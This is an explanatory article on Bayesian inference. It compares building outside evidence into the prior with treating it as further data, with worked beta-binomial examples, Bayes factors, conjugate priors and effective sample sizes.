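# Outside evidence in Bayesian inference: building it into the prior or treating it as further data

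## What are the two ways to use outside evidence?

In Bayesian inference, an investigator assigns probabilities to hypotheses and revises them by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. The rule is named after Thomas Bayes, whose essay on the subject was published posthumously in 1763. Statisticians use Bayesian inference to analyse experiments and surveys, and many philosophers see it as an account of how a rational person changes their mind.

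Outside evidence is information that bears on a study's question but does not come from the study itself, such as the result of an earlier trial or how a similar drug fared. Analysts usually have some before they start. In *An introduction to bayesian methods in health technology assessment*, Spiegelhalter, Myles and colleagues (1999) proposed defining Bayesian methods in their field as "the explicit quantitative use of external evidence", from the design of a study through to its reporting. They did so because judgements about a new treatment rarely rest on one study.

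That definition doesn't specify where in the calculation the outside evidence belongs. An analyst can build it into the probabilities held before looking at the new results, or combine it with the new results and treat both as data.

### An unknown recovery rate

Suppose researchers want to estimate a treatment's recovery rate, meaning the share of patients with the illness who would recover if they took it. Statisticians call an unknown quantity like this a parameter. Some years ago, a research team gave the treatment to 20 patients, and 12 recovered. A new team has now given it to 40 patients, and 27 recovered. For the new team's study, the results from the 20 earlier patients are outside evidence.

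The observed shares are 60% and 67.5%. Either could differ from the parameter, because chance strongly affects how many people recover in a group of 20 or 40.

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, which is the set of probabilities the analyst gives to hypotheses or parameter values before using a particular body of data. A simple prior for the recovery rate spreads the probability evenly from 0 to 100%, so the rate has a 10% probability of lying between 60% and 70%, and the same probability of lying in any other band of that width. Let this even spread be the starting prior, before the analyst uses either study.

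The data come in through the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data, read as a function of the hypothesis while the data stay fixed. If the true recovery rate is 60%, the probability of seeing exactly 12 recoveries in 20 patients is about 0.18. If the true rate is 50%, it is about 0.12. People often mistake the likelihood for the probability of the hypothesis. Jaynes (1995), in *Elementary Hypothesis Testing*, described it as a factor that may become a probability once it is multiplied by a prior and rescaled. Only the proportions between likelihoods matter, so it is often enough to give the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Here the ratio is 0.18 divided by 0.12, or 1.5, so 12 recoveries in 20 patients is rather weak evidence for a 60% rate over a 50% rate.

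Conditioning means replacing a probability with the probability given what one has learned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates this with American death figures for the year 2000. About 2.4 million of 275 million people died that year, so a randomly chosen American had a 0.9% probability of dying. Among the 16.6 million aged 75 or over, 1.36 million died, so conditioning on the person being in that group raises the probability to 8.2%.

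To condition the starting prior on the earlier study, the analyst multiplies the prior probability of each recovery rate by the likelihood of 12 in 20 at that rate, then rescales the products to sum to 1 (or integrate to 1, for a continuous quantity). The result is the posterior, the probabilities after using the data. The probability that the recovery rate is between 60% and 70% rises from 10% to about 33%.

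For comparing two hypotheses there is a shorter version of the rule, which works with odds. The odds of one hypothesis against another are the ratio of their probabilities. Write H and H′ for the hypotheses and D for the data, and read the upright bar as "given":

$$\frac{P(H \mid D)}{P(H' \mid D)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(H')} \times \frac{P(D \mid H)}{P(D \mid H')}$$

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Yudkowsky (2016) illustrates this rule with a medical test in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy, so the prior odds of sickness are 1 to 4. The test comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3. It raises the odds of sickness to 3 to 4 and the probability from 20% to about 43%, which means the patient is still more likely to be healthy than sick.

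### Two places for the earlier patients

To build the earlier study into the prior, the new team first updates the starting prior on the 12 recoveries in 20 patients. The result is the posterior above, which gives 33% to the band from 60% to 70%. The team then uses that posterior as the prior for the new study and updates it on the 27 recoveries in 40 patients. The data section of the finished paper includes only the 40 new patients. The earlier 20 affect the shape of the prior, but the paper doesn't mention them unless the team explains where its prior came from.

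On the data route, the team keeps the even starting prior and conditions on the earlier and new results together. This requires a likelihood for the pair, which gives the probability, at each possible recovery rate, of seeing 12 recoveries in 20 patients in one study and 27 in 40 in the other. The finished paper has an even prior and a data section with 60 patients, 39 of whom recovered.

Mackay and Springford (2023), in *Evaluating treatments in rare indications warrants a Bayesian approach*, write that information relating directly to the parameters can go into the prior, and information in the form of additional data can go into the likelihood. This is a sensible rule of thumb. An expert's hunch that the rate is "probably above a half", for example, is not patient data, so it fits naturally in the prior. But the rule allows either route for the earlier study, because the study is additional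 data and, once analysed, also provides a set of probabilities for the parameter.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines may be sold in the United States, has described outside evidence in both ways. Its draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), discusses REBYOTA, a product made from gut bacteria that prevents a recurring bowel infection. The main analysis of the product's large final trial used a Bayesian model to bring in data from an earlier, placebo-controlled trial of the same product, and the agency approved it in 2022. The guidance gives this as an example of an informative prior, one that carries outside evidence into the analysis, but in the same paragraph it also describes the model as incorporating data from the previous study. A short summary of the guidance, the FDA's *Use of Bayesian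 Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), mixes the two descriptions more freely. Its text says that the prior captures what people knew before the study, while its diagram shows "Prior Data" being combined with "Current Data". This wording suggests that the FDA does not expect the two approaches to give different results. Under conditions that can be stated exactly, Bayes's rule does give the same posterior either way.

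### Leaving the combination to readers

Many studies follow neither route. The new team could publish only its own result, 27 recoveries in 40 patients, with a measure of its precision, and let others interpret it alongside the earlier 20.

This is the usual practice in frequentist statistics, the approach behind most published clinical trials. A frequentist takes a probability to be a long-run frequency, meaning how often a result would occur if researchers repeated the same study many times. The recovery rate is a fixed number that would not vary across repetitions, so a frequentist assigns it no probabilities and uses no prior. The FDA guidance identifies the prior as the main difference between the two approaches.

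The measure of precision is most often a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. For 27 recoveries in 40, one standard formula (Wilson's) gives a range from about 52% to 80%. This does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the recovery rate lies between those limits. Mackay and Springford contrast frequentist statements, which are about how the method would perform over many trials, with Bayesian statements, which are about where the parameter probably is. They think the Bayesian kind is more useful to someone who has to make a decision, which is fair, although anyone making a Bayesian statement must first supply a prior.

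The interval from 52% to 80% does not depend on the earlier study's results. The new team would publish the same interval if that study had recorded 2 recoveries in 20 instead of 12.

Reporting standards support the custom but still allow papers to discuss other work. Under the CONSORT (2025) checklist for randomised trials, which many medical journals apply, authors report the result for each group and the estimated effect with its precision, such as a 95% confidence interval. A later item has them interpret the findings in light of other relevant evidence. So the new team's paper may well describe the earlier 20 patients in its discussion, but the reader has to decide how far those patients should change the estimated effect.

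Some readers do this formally, through a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies statistically and may use frequentist or Bayesian methods. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter by Deeks, Higgins and colleagues in the handbook used by the Cochrane network of medical reviewers, lists better precision and a chance to settle conflicting claims among the possible gains, but adds that a meta-analysis can also "mislead seriously". Other readers do it informally. A doctor who remembers the earlier trial sees 27 in 40 and thinks the treatment probably works for around two patients in three. The work is left to readers because of who they are and what they already know. Somebody still has to combine the 20 patients with the 40, and a reader who wants a posterior has to choose between the two routes, which the team declined to do.

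### Why the choice seems to matter

The same 12 recoveries among 20 earlier patients look like opinion in the prior and like fact in the data. If these patients go into the prior, a sceptical reader may complain that the team decided what to believe before looking at the data. The same reader would see a study with 60 patients and an even-handed prior if the team counted them as data.

The suspicion is more justified for some priors than for others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, people who disagree about how probable a hypothesis is can often still agree on how strongly it predicts the data, and scientists design experiments to make this possible. By Bayes's rule, any remaining disagreement then comes from their priors. That is a good reason to look harder at a prior whose origin nobody can explain. It is a much weaker reason to distrust a prior based on 12 recoveries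 in 20 patients, because that prior already includes the likelihood of the result, on which people could agree. They could still dispute the even starting prior, but treating the result as further data uses that starting prior too.

A prior can include facts as well as opinion. In an example from Jaynes, a warehouse holds boxes of parts from eleven machines. Ten of the machines make one defective part in six, and the eleventh makes one in three. If someone picks an unlabelled box, the prior odds that it came from the worst machine are 1 to 10, which is simply a count of the machines. Likelihoods also contain more judgement than they appear to. The figure of 0.18 for 12 recoveries in 20 depends on the unobserved assumptions that every patient has the same chance of recovery and that one patient's recovery does not affect another's.

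The FDA guidance distinguishes informative priors, which bring outside evidence into the analysis, from noninformative ones, which express general uncertainty, and calls for more justification of the informative kind. These labels can distract here because the new team uses the same 20 patients on either route. Its prior is informative if it builds those patients into the prior, but it can truthfully call its prior close to noninformative if it treats them as further data. A reviewer who looked only at the prior would question the team in the first case and not in the second. The guidance's specific questions are more useful. They cover the quality and age of the earlier data, whether the patients and the outcome were similar, and whether ordinary care has changed since. These questions are about the 20 patients themselves, so the team should be able to answer them on either route.

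Some of the trouble comes from the word "prior", which sounds as though it means "before all experience". Jaynes blamed this partly on the older phrase "a priori probabilities", since Immanuel Kant had used "a priori" for what one can know independently of experience. A statistician's prior normally draws on a lot of experience and is prior only to a particular body of data. Jaynes wrote that "one man's prior probability is another man's posterior probability". For example, the 33% probability that the recovery rate lies between 60% and 70% is a posterior with respect to the earlier study and a prior with respect to the new one.

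Prior information can arrive after the data. Jaynes describes scientists who gathered a mass of data and then, before analysing it, received surprising news that changed their ideas about how to do so. The news still counts as prior information because it is not part of the data. He called the division of the total evidence into "data" and "prior information" an arbitrary choice, made for convenience in organising a chain of inferences. If the new team heard of the 20 earlier patients only after collecting data from its own 40, it could still include the earlier results in the prior.

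## Why does Bayes's rule give the same posterior either way?

Jaynes called the split between "data" and "prior information" arbitrary, and algebra shows why an analyst can count the earlier patients as either without changing the posterior. The posterior is a product of three factors. Building the earlier study into the prior (the prior route) and treating it as further data (the data route) differ only in which two factors the analyst multiplies first.

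### The derivation

Write θ (the Greek letter theta) for the parameter, e for the outside evidence and x for the new data. The starting prior is p(θ). The derivation needs only the multiplication rule, which Lindley (2000), in *The Philosophy of Statistics*, counts among the basic rules of probability: the probability that two things are both true is the probability of one of them times the probability of the other given the first. Applying it twice gives the joint probability of all three quantities:

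$$p(\theta, e, x) = p(\theta)\; p(e \mid \theta)\; p(x \mid \theta, e)$$

To get the posterior, divide by p(e, x), the overall probability of the evidence. That number is the same for every value of θ, so it affects only the scale. With the sign ∝ for "is proportional to":

$$p(\theta \mid e, x) \propto p(\theta)\; p(e \mid \theta)\; p(x \mid \theta, e)$$

On the prior route, the analyst starts with the first two factors. Their product, once rescaled, is p(θ | e), the posterior from the outside evidence alone, which then serves as the prior for the new study:

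$$p(\theta \mid e, x) \propto \big[\,p(\theta)\; p(e \mid \theta)\,\big]\; p(x \mid \theta, e) \propto p(\theta \mid e)\; p(x \mid \theta, e)$$

On the data route, the analyst starts with the last two. By the multiplication rule their product is p(e, x | θ), the likelihood of both bodies of evidence together:

$$p(\theta \mid e, x) \propto p(\theta)\; \big[\,p(e \mid \theta)\; p(x \mid \theta, e)\,\big] = p(\theta)\; p(e, x \mid \theta)$$

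Both routes multiply the same terms, and grouping them differently does not change the product. The total divisor is also the same, because the prior route divides by p(e) and later by p(x | e), and the product of those two is p(e, x), which the data route divides by. The posteriors are therefore exactly equal, however small the studies are.

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook on choosing repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, proves the same equality as a lemma. The equality is useful in astronomy, where some models take a great deal of computing to fit. *Computational statistics using the Bayesian Inference Engine* (2012) recommends keeping the posterior from such a fit and using it as the prior when data arrive from another wave band, instead of refitting from scratch.

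### Sixty patients by both routes

The arithmetic for the recovery rate is easy because the even starting prior belongs to a family of curves called beta distributions. Beta(a, b) has a height proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1) and a mean of a/(a+b). Beta(1, 1) is flat, so it is the even spread from 0 to 100%.

The likelihood of 12 recoveries in 20 patients is 125,970 × θ^12 × (1−θ)^8, where 125,970 is the number of ways to pick which 12 of the 20 recover. Multiplying a beta curve by this likelihood adds 12 to the exponent of θ and 8 to the exponent of 1−θ. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, states the general rule that a Beta(a, b) prior and y responses among n patients give a Beta(a + y, b + n − y) posterior.

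On the prior route, the earlier study's 12 recoveries and 8 failures turn Beta(1,1) into Beta(13,9), and the new study's 27 recoveries and 13 failures then turn that into Beta(40,22). On the data route, the team first adds the two studies' counts together. The total of 39 recoveries and 21 failures turns Beta(1,1) into Beta(40,22) in one step.

This posterior has a mean of 64.5%, with 95% of its probability between about 52% and 76%. The band from 60% to 70% had a probability of 10% at the start and 33% after the earlier study, and now has 59%.

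If both groups of patients share one recovery rate, we can add them up without changing the posterior. Seeing 12 recoveries in one study and 27 in the other is less probable than seeing 39 in 60, because the 39 could have split between the studies in other ways. But the first probability is about 19% of the second whatever the recovery rate, and a factor that is the same at every rate cancels in the rescaling.

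The two routes also agree when there are only two hypotheses. Suppose the recovery rate is either 60% or 50%, at even odds. The likelihood ratio in favour of 60% is 1.50 for the earlier study and 7.55 for the new one. The prior route takes the odds from 1 to 1.50 and then to 11.3. The data route multiplies the even odds once by 11.3, the likelihood ratio for the combined 39 recoveries in 60. Either way, the 60% hypothesis ends with a probability of about 92%.

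### Where independence comes in

The derivation did not assume that the studies were independent. Its last factor was p(x | θ, e), the probability of the new data given both the parameter and the outside evidence. The recovery calculation replaced this factor with the ordinary likelihood p(x | θ), which leaves out the earlier study. This replacement is correct only under conditional independence, meaning that once the parameter is known, neither body of evidence gives further information about the other. *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) presents this replacement as a separate step in its derivation for two experiments. When independence fails, it recommends treating the experiments as a single, more complex one.

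The two studies are independent only if the recovery rate, θ, is given. Under the uniform starting prior, a new patient has a 50% chance of recovering. After 12 recoveries in 20, the chance is 59%, so the earlier results are informative about the new patient. If the recovery rate were known to be 60%, they would not be, because the new patient's chance would be 60% whatever happened to the other 20. The members of a random sample are also independent only given θ, and Lindley thought it "ridiculous" to call them independent while using them to predict the next one.

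In *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, Lindley (1980) warned that scientists often assume independence without thinking about it, for instance by ignoring the information in a colleague's paper. He saw it as one attraction of Bayesian methods that they combine all the information, so analysts have to consider such assumptions carefully.

Ly, Etz and colleagues (2018), in *Replication Bayes factors from evidence updating*, reanalysed two experiments on whether great apes expect a person to act on a false belief. The apes watched someone who was wrong about where an object was, and the experimenters recorded whether each ape looked first where the person believed it to be. In the first experiment 20 of 30 apes did, and in the second 17 of 22. Starting from a Beta(1,1) prior, updating on the first experiment and then on the second gives Beta(38,16), the same posterior as updating on all 52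 looks at once.

However, 29 of the 30 apes in the second experiment had also been in the first. If some apes are more inclined than others to look at the right place, two looks by the same ape are not conditionally independent given the overall proportion. Both routes treat them as independent, so both would produce the same wrong posterior, probably one that is too narrow. Agreement between the routes therefore confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show that the likelihood is right.

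### The conditions

The equality is a theorem, so when two analysts take different routes and get different posteriors, they must have put different things in. There are five conditions to check:

1. Both routes begin from one starting prior. An analyst who pools the 60 patients but starts from Beta(2,2), because that is the software's default, gets Beta(41,23) instead of Beta(40,22).
2. Both routes use one set of hypotheses about one parameter. If the team rules out recovery rates below 50% before using the earlier study, no later data can bring them back, because zero times any likelihood is zero. The parameter must also be the same in both studies. Lesaffre, Banbeta and colleagues (2023), in *Borrowing information from historical data*, show that using an old study's posterior as the new prior is equivalent to pooling, and caution that pooling assumes the studies measure exactly the same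 effect.
3. The whole likelihood of the outside evidence goes into the prior. A recovery rate of "60%" could come from 12 patients in 20 or from 120 in 200. The corresponding priors are Beta(13,9) and Beta(121,81), and the second is much harder to shift.
4. Each piece of evidence enters once. A team that uses Beta(13,9) as its prior and then also counts the earlier patients among its 60 gets Beta(52,30), the posterior for 80 patients when there were only 60.
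5. The likelihood allows for any dependence between the bodies of evidence. *The Sequential Nature of Science* (2025), which treats science as a chain of studies where each posterior becomes the next prior, requires a joint probability model connecting the parameter to all the studies in the chain.

The theorem also assumes that the analyst is certain of the evidence, for example that exactly 12 of the earlier patients recovered.

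The third condition can be hard to meet. A Beta(13,9) posterior takes two numbers to write down, but many posteriors have no such formula. Ly and colleagues point out that an earlier method for t tests, which compare the averages of two groups, had to approximate the first study's posterior with a normal curve before using it as a prior. Treating the first study as further data avoids that approximation.

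### How much credit the new study gets

The routes differ on one figure. Suppose about half of patients recover without treatment, so the team wants to know whether the recovery rate with treatment is exactly 50%. It compares a fair-coin model, which fixes θ at 0.5, with a uniform model, which spreads probability evenly over values of θ from 0 to 1.

Bayesians compare models using the Bayes factor, the ratio of the models' likelihoods. If a model does not fix the parameter's value, its likelihood is the average probability of the data across the possible values, weighted by their prior probabilities. Under the uniform model, all 41 possible counts of recoveries among 40 patients are equally probable, so 27 recoveries has a probability of 1/41, or 0.0244. Under the fair-coin model, the probability is 0.0109. The new study alone therefore favours the uniform model by a factor of 2.2.

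On the prior route, the earlier study has already changed the uniform model's weights from even to Beta(13,9), which puts more weight on recovery rates close to the one observed in the new study. Averaged with these weights, the probability of 27 recoveries in 40 patients is 0.0654. The fair-coin model has no weights to adjust, so its probability stays at 0.0109, and the Bayes factor for the same 40 patients is now 6.0.

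| Data | Weights within the uniform model | Bayes factor for the uniform model |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier study (12 of 20) | Beta(1,1) | 0.40 |
| New study alone (27 of 40) | Beta(1,1) | 2.2 |
| New study after the earlier one | Beta(13,9) | 6.0 |
| Both studies together | Beta(1,1) | 2.4 |

The earlier study favours the fair coin, because 12 in 20 is close to half and the uniform model spends much of its probability on results such as 2 in 20. This is why the final odds agree. At even starting odds, the prior route takes the odds on the uniform model down to 0.40 and then multiplies them by 6.0, which gives 2.4. The data route multiplies 1 by 2.4. Either way the uniform model ends with a probability of about 70%. In symbols:

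$$BF(e, x) = BF(e) \times BF(x \mid e)$$

If the team multiplies the two stand-alone Bayes factors, 0.40 and 2.2, it gets 0.88 and wrongly concludes that the studies together slightly favour the fair coin. It would also be a mistake to carry over the Beta(13,9) weights but reset the odds between the models to even. The odds would then come out at 6.0 and the probability at 86%, because the team would have used the earlier study to improve the uniform model's predictions but ignored its evidence against that model. *Model-averaged Bayesian t tests* avoids this by updating the probabilities of the models along with the priors inside them.

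There was no such gap in the comparison of 60% with 50%. The new study's likelihood ratio was 7.55 whether the earlier study was built into the prior or treated as further data. Each of those hypotheses specifies a single recovery rate, so there were no weights on different rates for the earlier study to change.

The same data can even favour one model when taken alone and the other when taken after earlier data. Bayesian Spectacles' *Bayes Factors for Those who Hate Bayes Factors, Part II*, a blog post by the psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, uses an invented trial of chiropractic treatment for neck pain with ten pairs of patients. In five pairs the treated patient does better, and in the other five the patient given a sham treatment does. Suppose the five successes come in first and the five failures second. Taken alone, each batch favours the uniform model by a factor of 5.33, because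 five identical results in a row are unlikely from a fair coin. Yet the ten pairs together favour the fair coin by 2.71. After the first batch, the uniform model gives further successes a higher probability, so the five failures now favour the fair coin by 14.44. Dividing that by the first batch's 5.33 gives the 2.71 for all ten pairs.

Many statisticians dislike Bayes factors because they depend heavily on the prior within each model. Wagenmakers answers that without this dependence the Bayes factors from separate batches could not combine to give the right total. This is a good reply to anyone who wants the dependence removed altogether, but it doesn't help much against the complaint that a particular prior is a poor one. Under the uniform model, recovery rates of 2% and 60% are equally plausible, and a prior that a doctor would find realistic might have given the earlier study a Bayes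 factor quite different from 0.40.

Both 2.2 and 6.0 are correct, but they come from tests of different questions. *How to quantify the evidence for the absence of a correlation* puts the two kinds of test at opposite ends of a scale of sensitivity to past research. One is used to test whether there is an effect when little is known beforehand, and the other to test whether the effect is similar to the one found before or absent.

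The formula also gives the second kind of answer if we divide the joint Bayes factor by the earlier one, so nobody has to write down the earlier posterior. Ly and colleagues apply this to a golf experiment in which people putted better with a ball they had been told was lucky. The original data give a Bayes factor of 1.82 in favour of an effect. Combining them with a larger replication gives a Bayes factor of 0.318. The replication therefore contributes a factor of 0.318 divided by 1.82, or about 0.17, which is evidence of nearly 6 to 1 against the effect.

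### From a saying to a requirement

The idea that evidence can be added in stages is old. Wagenmakers quotes the British statistician Harold Jeffreys, who wrote in 1938 that the order in which data are introduced does not matter. The popular version, "Today's posterior is tomorrow's prior", is Lindley's. Ly and colleagues quote it from one of his earlier works, and he repeats it in *The Philosophy of Statistics* while objecting, much as Jaynes did, to the words "prior" and "posterior". Lindley preferred to include a person's background knowledge, K, in the notation, writing p(θ | K) before the data and p(θ | x, K) after. The recovery team's final answer is then p(θ | e, x, K), which does not show which evidence went into the prior.

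For Jeffreys and Lindley, the agreement follows from the rules of probability. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016), in *A general framework for updating belief distributions*, instead start by requiring the agreement and ask which updating rules satisfy that requirement.

They do this because a likelihood is sometimes unavailable. Someone may want to learn the median of a population without having any idea of the shape of its distribution. They can still score how badly a candidate median θ fits an observation x, for example by the distance between them. Such a score is a loss function, l(θ, x). An updating rule, ψ, takes a loss and a prior π(θ) and returns a posterior. Bissiri and colleagues require that

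$$\psi\{l(\theta, x_2),\ \psi\{l(\theta, x_1), \pi(\theta)\}\} = \psi\{l(\theta, x_1) + l(\theta, x_2),\ \pi(\theta)\}$$

On the left, the analyst updates on the first observation and uses the result as the prior for the second. On the right, the analyst adds the losses and updates once.

Some natural-sounding rules fail this test, such as "move your estimate halfway to whatever the new data show". If the estimate starts at 50%, the earlier study's 60% moves it to 55%, and the new study's 67.5% then moves it to about 61%. The pooled studies show 65%, which would move the estimate from 50% to only 57.5%.

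Bissiri and colleagues add four milder assumptions. Discarding some values of θ before the update must have the same effect as discarding them afterwards. A larger loss for some values must lower their posterior probability. A loss that is the same for every θ must leave the prior alone, and adding a constant to a loss must change nothing. They prove that only one form of rule then remains:

$$\pi(\theta \mid x) \propto e^{-l(\theta, x)}\; \pi(\theta)$$

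The formula uses an exponential because losses add while probabilities multiply, and an exponential turns sums into products. If the loss l is minus the logarithm of the likelihood, then e^(−l) is the likelihood and the formula is Bayes's rule.

*Coherent Information Deletion* (2026) applies the requirement in reverse to find how to remove data already included in a posterior. In the recovery example, removing the earlier study from Beta(40,22) leaves Beta(28,14), the posterior from the new study alone.

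Agreement between the two routes does not determine how much the data should count relative to the prior. Multiplying every loss by the same weight leaves the two sides of the requirement equal. With a weight of one half, each patient counts half as much as under Bayes's rule. The recovery data then turn Beta(1,1) into Beta(7,5) and then Beta(20.5,11.5), and pooling the patients also gives Beta(20.5,11.5). *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, 2013), the preprint of the same work, offers several ways to choose the weight without requiring any of them. A likelihood needs no such choice, because the probability model sets its scale.

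Researchers disagree about whether the more general rule describes beliefs at all. Bissiri and colleagues regard its output as a valid statement of belief about θ. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, prove that the rule is ordinary conditioning only when the loss is minus the log-likelihood, apart from a scale factor and a term that depends only on the data. They see any other output as a way of choosing between options, with the prior as a default. The rule meets the agreement requirement in both cases, so that requirement cannot settle the dispute. But McAlinn and Takanashi also find a practical difference, because adding a term that depends only on the data leaves the posterior unchanged and rescales the quantity used to calculate Bayes factors. Without a likelihood, two analysts could therefore agree on every posterior and still have no definite Bayes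 factor to report.

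## Can a prior always be rewritten as data?

On the prior route, 12 recoveries in 20 patients become a Beta(13,9) prior. The calculation also runs backwards. Dividing a prior q(θ) by the starting prior p(θ) leaves the likelihood of data e that would turn one into the other, apart from a constant:

$$\frac{q(\theta)}{p(\theta)} \propto p(e \mid \theta)$$

Dividing a Beta(13,9) prior by the uniform prior gives θ^12 × (1−θ)^8, the likelihood of 12 recoveries and 8 failures. Someone who saw only the prior, with no explanation, could not tell whether anybody had treated those patients. An expert might have drawn the same curve from a hunch, in which case the 20 patients would be imaginary observations, data that nobody collected but that would have the same effect as the prior.

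Whether every prior can be rewritten as data depends on what counts as data. If any conceivable experiment counts, almost every prior can be. Suppose we start with a prior p and want to reach a prior q that is never more than five times as high as p. If a lamp lights up with probability q(θ)/(5p(θ)) when the recovery rate is θ, seeing it light up updates p to exactly q. But this is circular, because designing the lamp requires knowing q. It is more useful to ask which priors could have come from the kind of data that the study itself collects.

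### Counts and measurements

A uniform prior becomes Beta(a,b) after a−1 recoveries and b−1 failures, but these counts can be fractional or negative. *Bayesian Power‐Based Sample Size Determination for Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* uses Beta(1.8,0.2) as one of its priors, which no sample could produce from a uniform prior because it would require 0.8 of a recovery and −0.8 of a failure.

The count also depends on the baseline. Some analysts start from Beta(0,0), whose height is proportional to 1/(θ(1−θ)). The area under this curve is infinite, so it is not a probability distribution, but it usually gives a posterior that is one after some data are observed. Getting from Beta(0,0) to Beta(13,9) takes 13 recoveries and 9 failures, so the prior is equivalent to 22 patients, instead of the 20 counted from the uniform prior. The counts differ by two because updating Beta(0,0) on one recovery and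 one failure gives the uniform prior.

The uniform baseline is flat in the recovery rate, while the Beta(0,0) baseline is flat in the log odds of recovery. To an analyst who thinks in odds, the uniform prior already contains information, since it gives 95% probability to odds from 1:39 to 39:1. Jones, Trangucci and Chen (2020), in *Quantifying Observed Prior Impact*, point out that there is no universal "non-informative" prior to measure from, so any count of imaginary patients needs a stated baseline.

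A normal prior converts into a measurement. If a study measures θ and gets m with standard error s, the likelihood is proportional to

$$e^{-(m-\theta)^2/2s^2}$$

Swapping m and θ leaves the formula unchanged, so as a function of θ it is a normal curve with mean m and standard deviation s. A normal prior therefore acts like a flat prior over the whole number line combined with one measurement. For example, a doctor who thinks that a drug lowers blood pressure by 8 points, give or take 4, has the same beliefs as someone who started with a flat prior and then read a trial reporting a reduction of 8 with a standard error of 4. If a new trial then reports 2 with a standard error of 3, the posterior has a mean of 4.2 and a standard deviation of 2.4. A simple meta-analysis of two such trials would give the same figures.

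### Conjugate priors

Beta and normal priors translate so neatly into data because they are conjugate. By the usual definition, a family of priors is conjugate to a type of data if updating any member of the family on such data gives another member. Diaconis and Ylvisaker (1979), in *Conjugate Priors for Exponential Families*, showed that this definition is too weak. Multiplying every beta curve by the same positive, bounded function, however irregular, gives a family that also meets the definition.

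They found a better way to single out the familiar families, using the posterior mean. If the prior mean is x₀ and a sample of n observations has mean x̄, a conjugate prior gives

$$\text{posterior mean} = \frac{n_0 x_0 + n\bar{x}}{n_0 + n}$$

The prior fixes n₀, which they remark "might be thought of as a prior sample size". For Beta(13,9) it is 22. Weighted by 22 and 40, the prior mean of 13/22 and the new study's 27/40 average to 40/62, or 64.5%, as before. For many standard models they also proved the converse, that only a conjugate prior makes the posterior mean such a weighted average. The converse fails when a fixed number of patients either recover or don't. With 40 patients, a prior of another shape gives the same posterior means as a beta prior if the two have the same averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θ^41.

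Geyer (2023), in *Stat 5421 Lecture Notes*, argues for conjugate priors on the grounds that they could have come from data. An analyst who starts with a flat prior and updates on past observations always ends up with a conjugate prior. He concedes that the argument depends on starting with a flat prior. In his "method of made-up data", the analyst invents results and builds the prior from them. To rate volleyball teams, he imagines that each team has played two games against an imaginary team of fixed ability, winning one and losing one. This keeps the estimates finite even for a team that won all its real games.

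### Invented records in ordinary software

Epidemiologists have rewritten priors as data to run Bayesian analyses on software that has no place to enter a prior. The analyst adds invented records to the dataset and runs an ordinary regression. In *Data augmentation priors for Bayesian and semi-Bayes analyses*, Greenland and Christensen (2001) trace the idea to Laplace in the 18th century.

Greenland and Christensen's example compares 140 women with breast cancer and 222 of the women's sisters on 87 items from a diet questionnaire. With only about four women for each quantity to estimate, ordinary regression gave extreme results. It estimated that each unit of white wine multiplied the odds of cancer by 7.57, with a 95% interval from 1.68 to 34.1. Under the prior, any effect a food still had after accounting for nutrients was 95% likely to lie between halving and doubling the odds. Greenland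 and Christensen represented this prior by adding 348 invented records to the 362 real ones. The estimate for white wine fell to 1.25, with an interval from 0.81 to 1.93. A specialised program that applied the prior directly gave 1.23.

Writing the prior as data makes its strength easier to judge. A prior interval from a half to 2 is what we would get from 32 pairs of sisters in which only one sister drank white wine, if the drinker was the sister with cancer in 16 pairs and the healthy sister in the other 16. A reader can then ask whether background knowledge about an average food amounts to 32 such pairs, in a study with only 140 sets of sisters for all 87 foods.

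Greenland and Christensen warn that the number of invented records does not indicate this strength. They shrank the exposures in their invented pairs by a factor of 10, which made each pair much less informative, and compensated by counting each of the 174 pairs 198.5 times, so the software processed about 34,500 pairs. Without the shrinking, the method needs the equivalent of 87 pairs to represent the same prior, but it does so less accurately and gives a white wine figure of 1.75. *Solutions to problems of nonexistence of parameter estimates and sparse data bias* provides a more extreme example, with a prior so weak that it allows an event rate to differ a thousandfold in either direction. By that paper's formula, the one invented record for each effect contains about 8 million events.

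### Effective sample size

The effective sample size of a prior is the number of observations that would carry about as much information as the prior. For Beta(a,b), the standard answer is a+b. For a normal prior with standard deviation s, it is (σ/s)², where σ is the standard deviation of a single observation.

For other priors, Morita, Thall and Müller give a general rule in *Determining the effective sample size of a parametric prior*. They start from a vague prior and update it on hypothetical samples of various sizes. The effective sample size is the size of the sample whose posterior is closest to the actual prior. They measure closeness by comparing how sharply the logarithm of each density bends, since a sharper bend means a narrower peak.

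Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes*, compare the curvatures at every value of the parameter instead of only at the prior mean, and average the result over the prior:

$$\text{ESS} = E_\theta\left[\frac{i(p(\theta))}{i_F(\theta)}\right]$$

Here i(p(θ)) is the curvature of the log prior, and i_F(θ) is the curvature that one observation contributes on average. They chose this rule because it passes a test that the older ones fail. The test is that if a prior is worth 50 observations and the analyst plans to collect 100 more, the posterior should on average be worth 150.

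In the recovery example, this rule values the uniform prior at 0 patients, so to pass the test, the posterior after 20 patients must be worth 20 on average. The rule values the posterior at 22 for any count of recoveries from 1 to 19, including the count that gives Beta(13,9), and at 1 for a count of 0 or 20. All 21 counts are equally probable under the uniform prior, so the average is exactly 20 and the rule passes. But valuing 20 recoveries in 20 patients at one patient is hard to defend, so passing the test on average doesn't make the rule sensible in every case.

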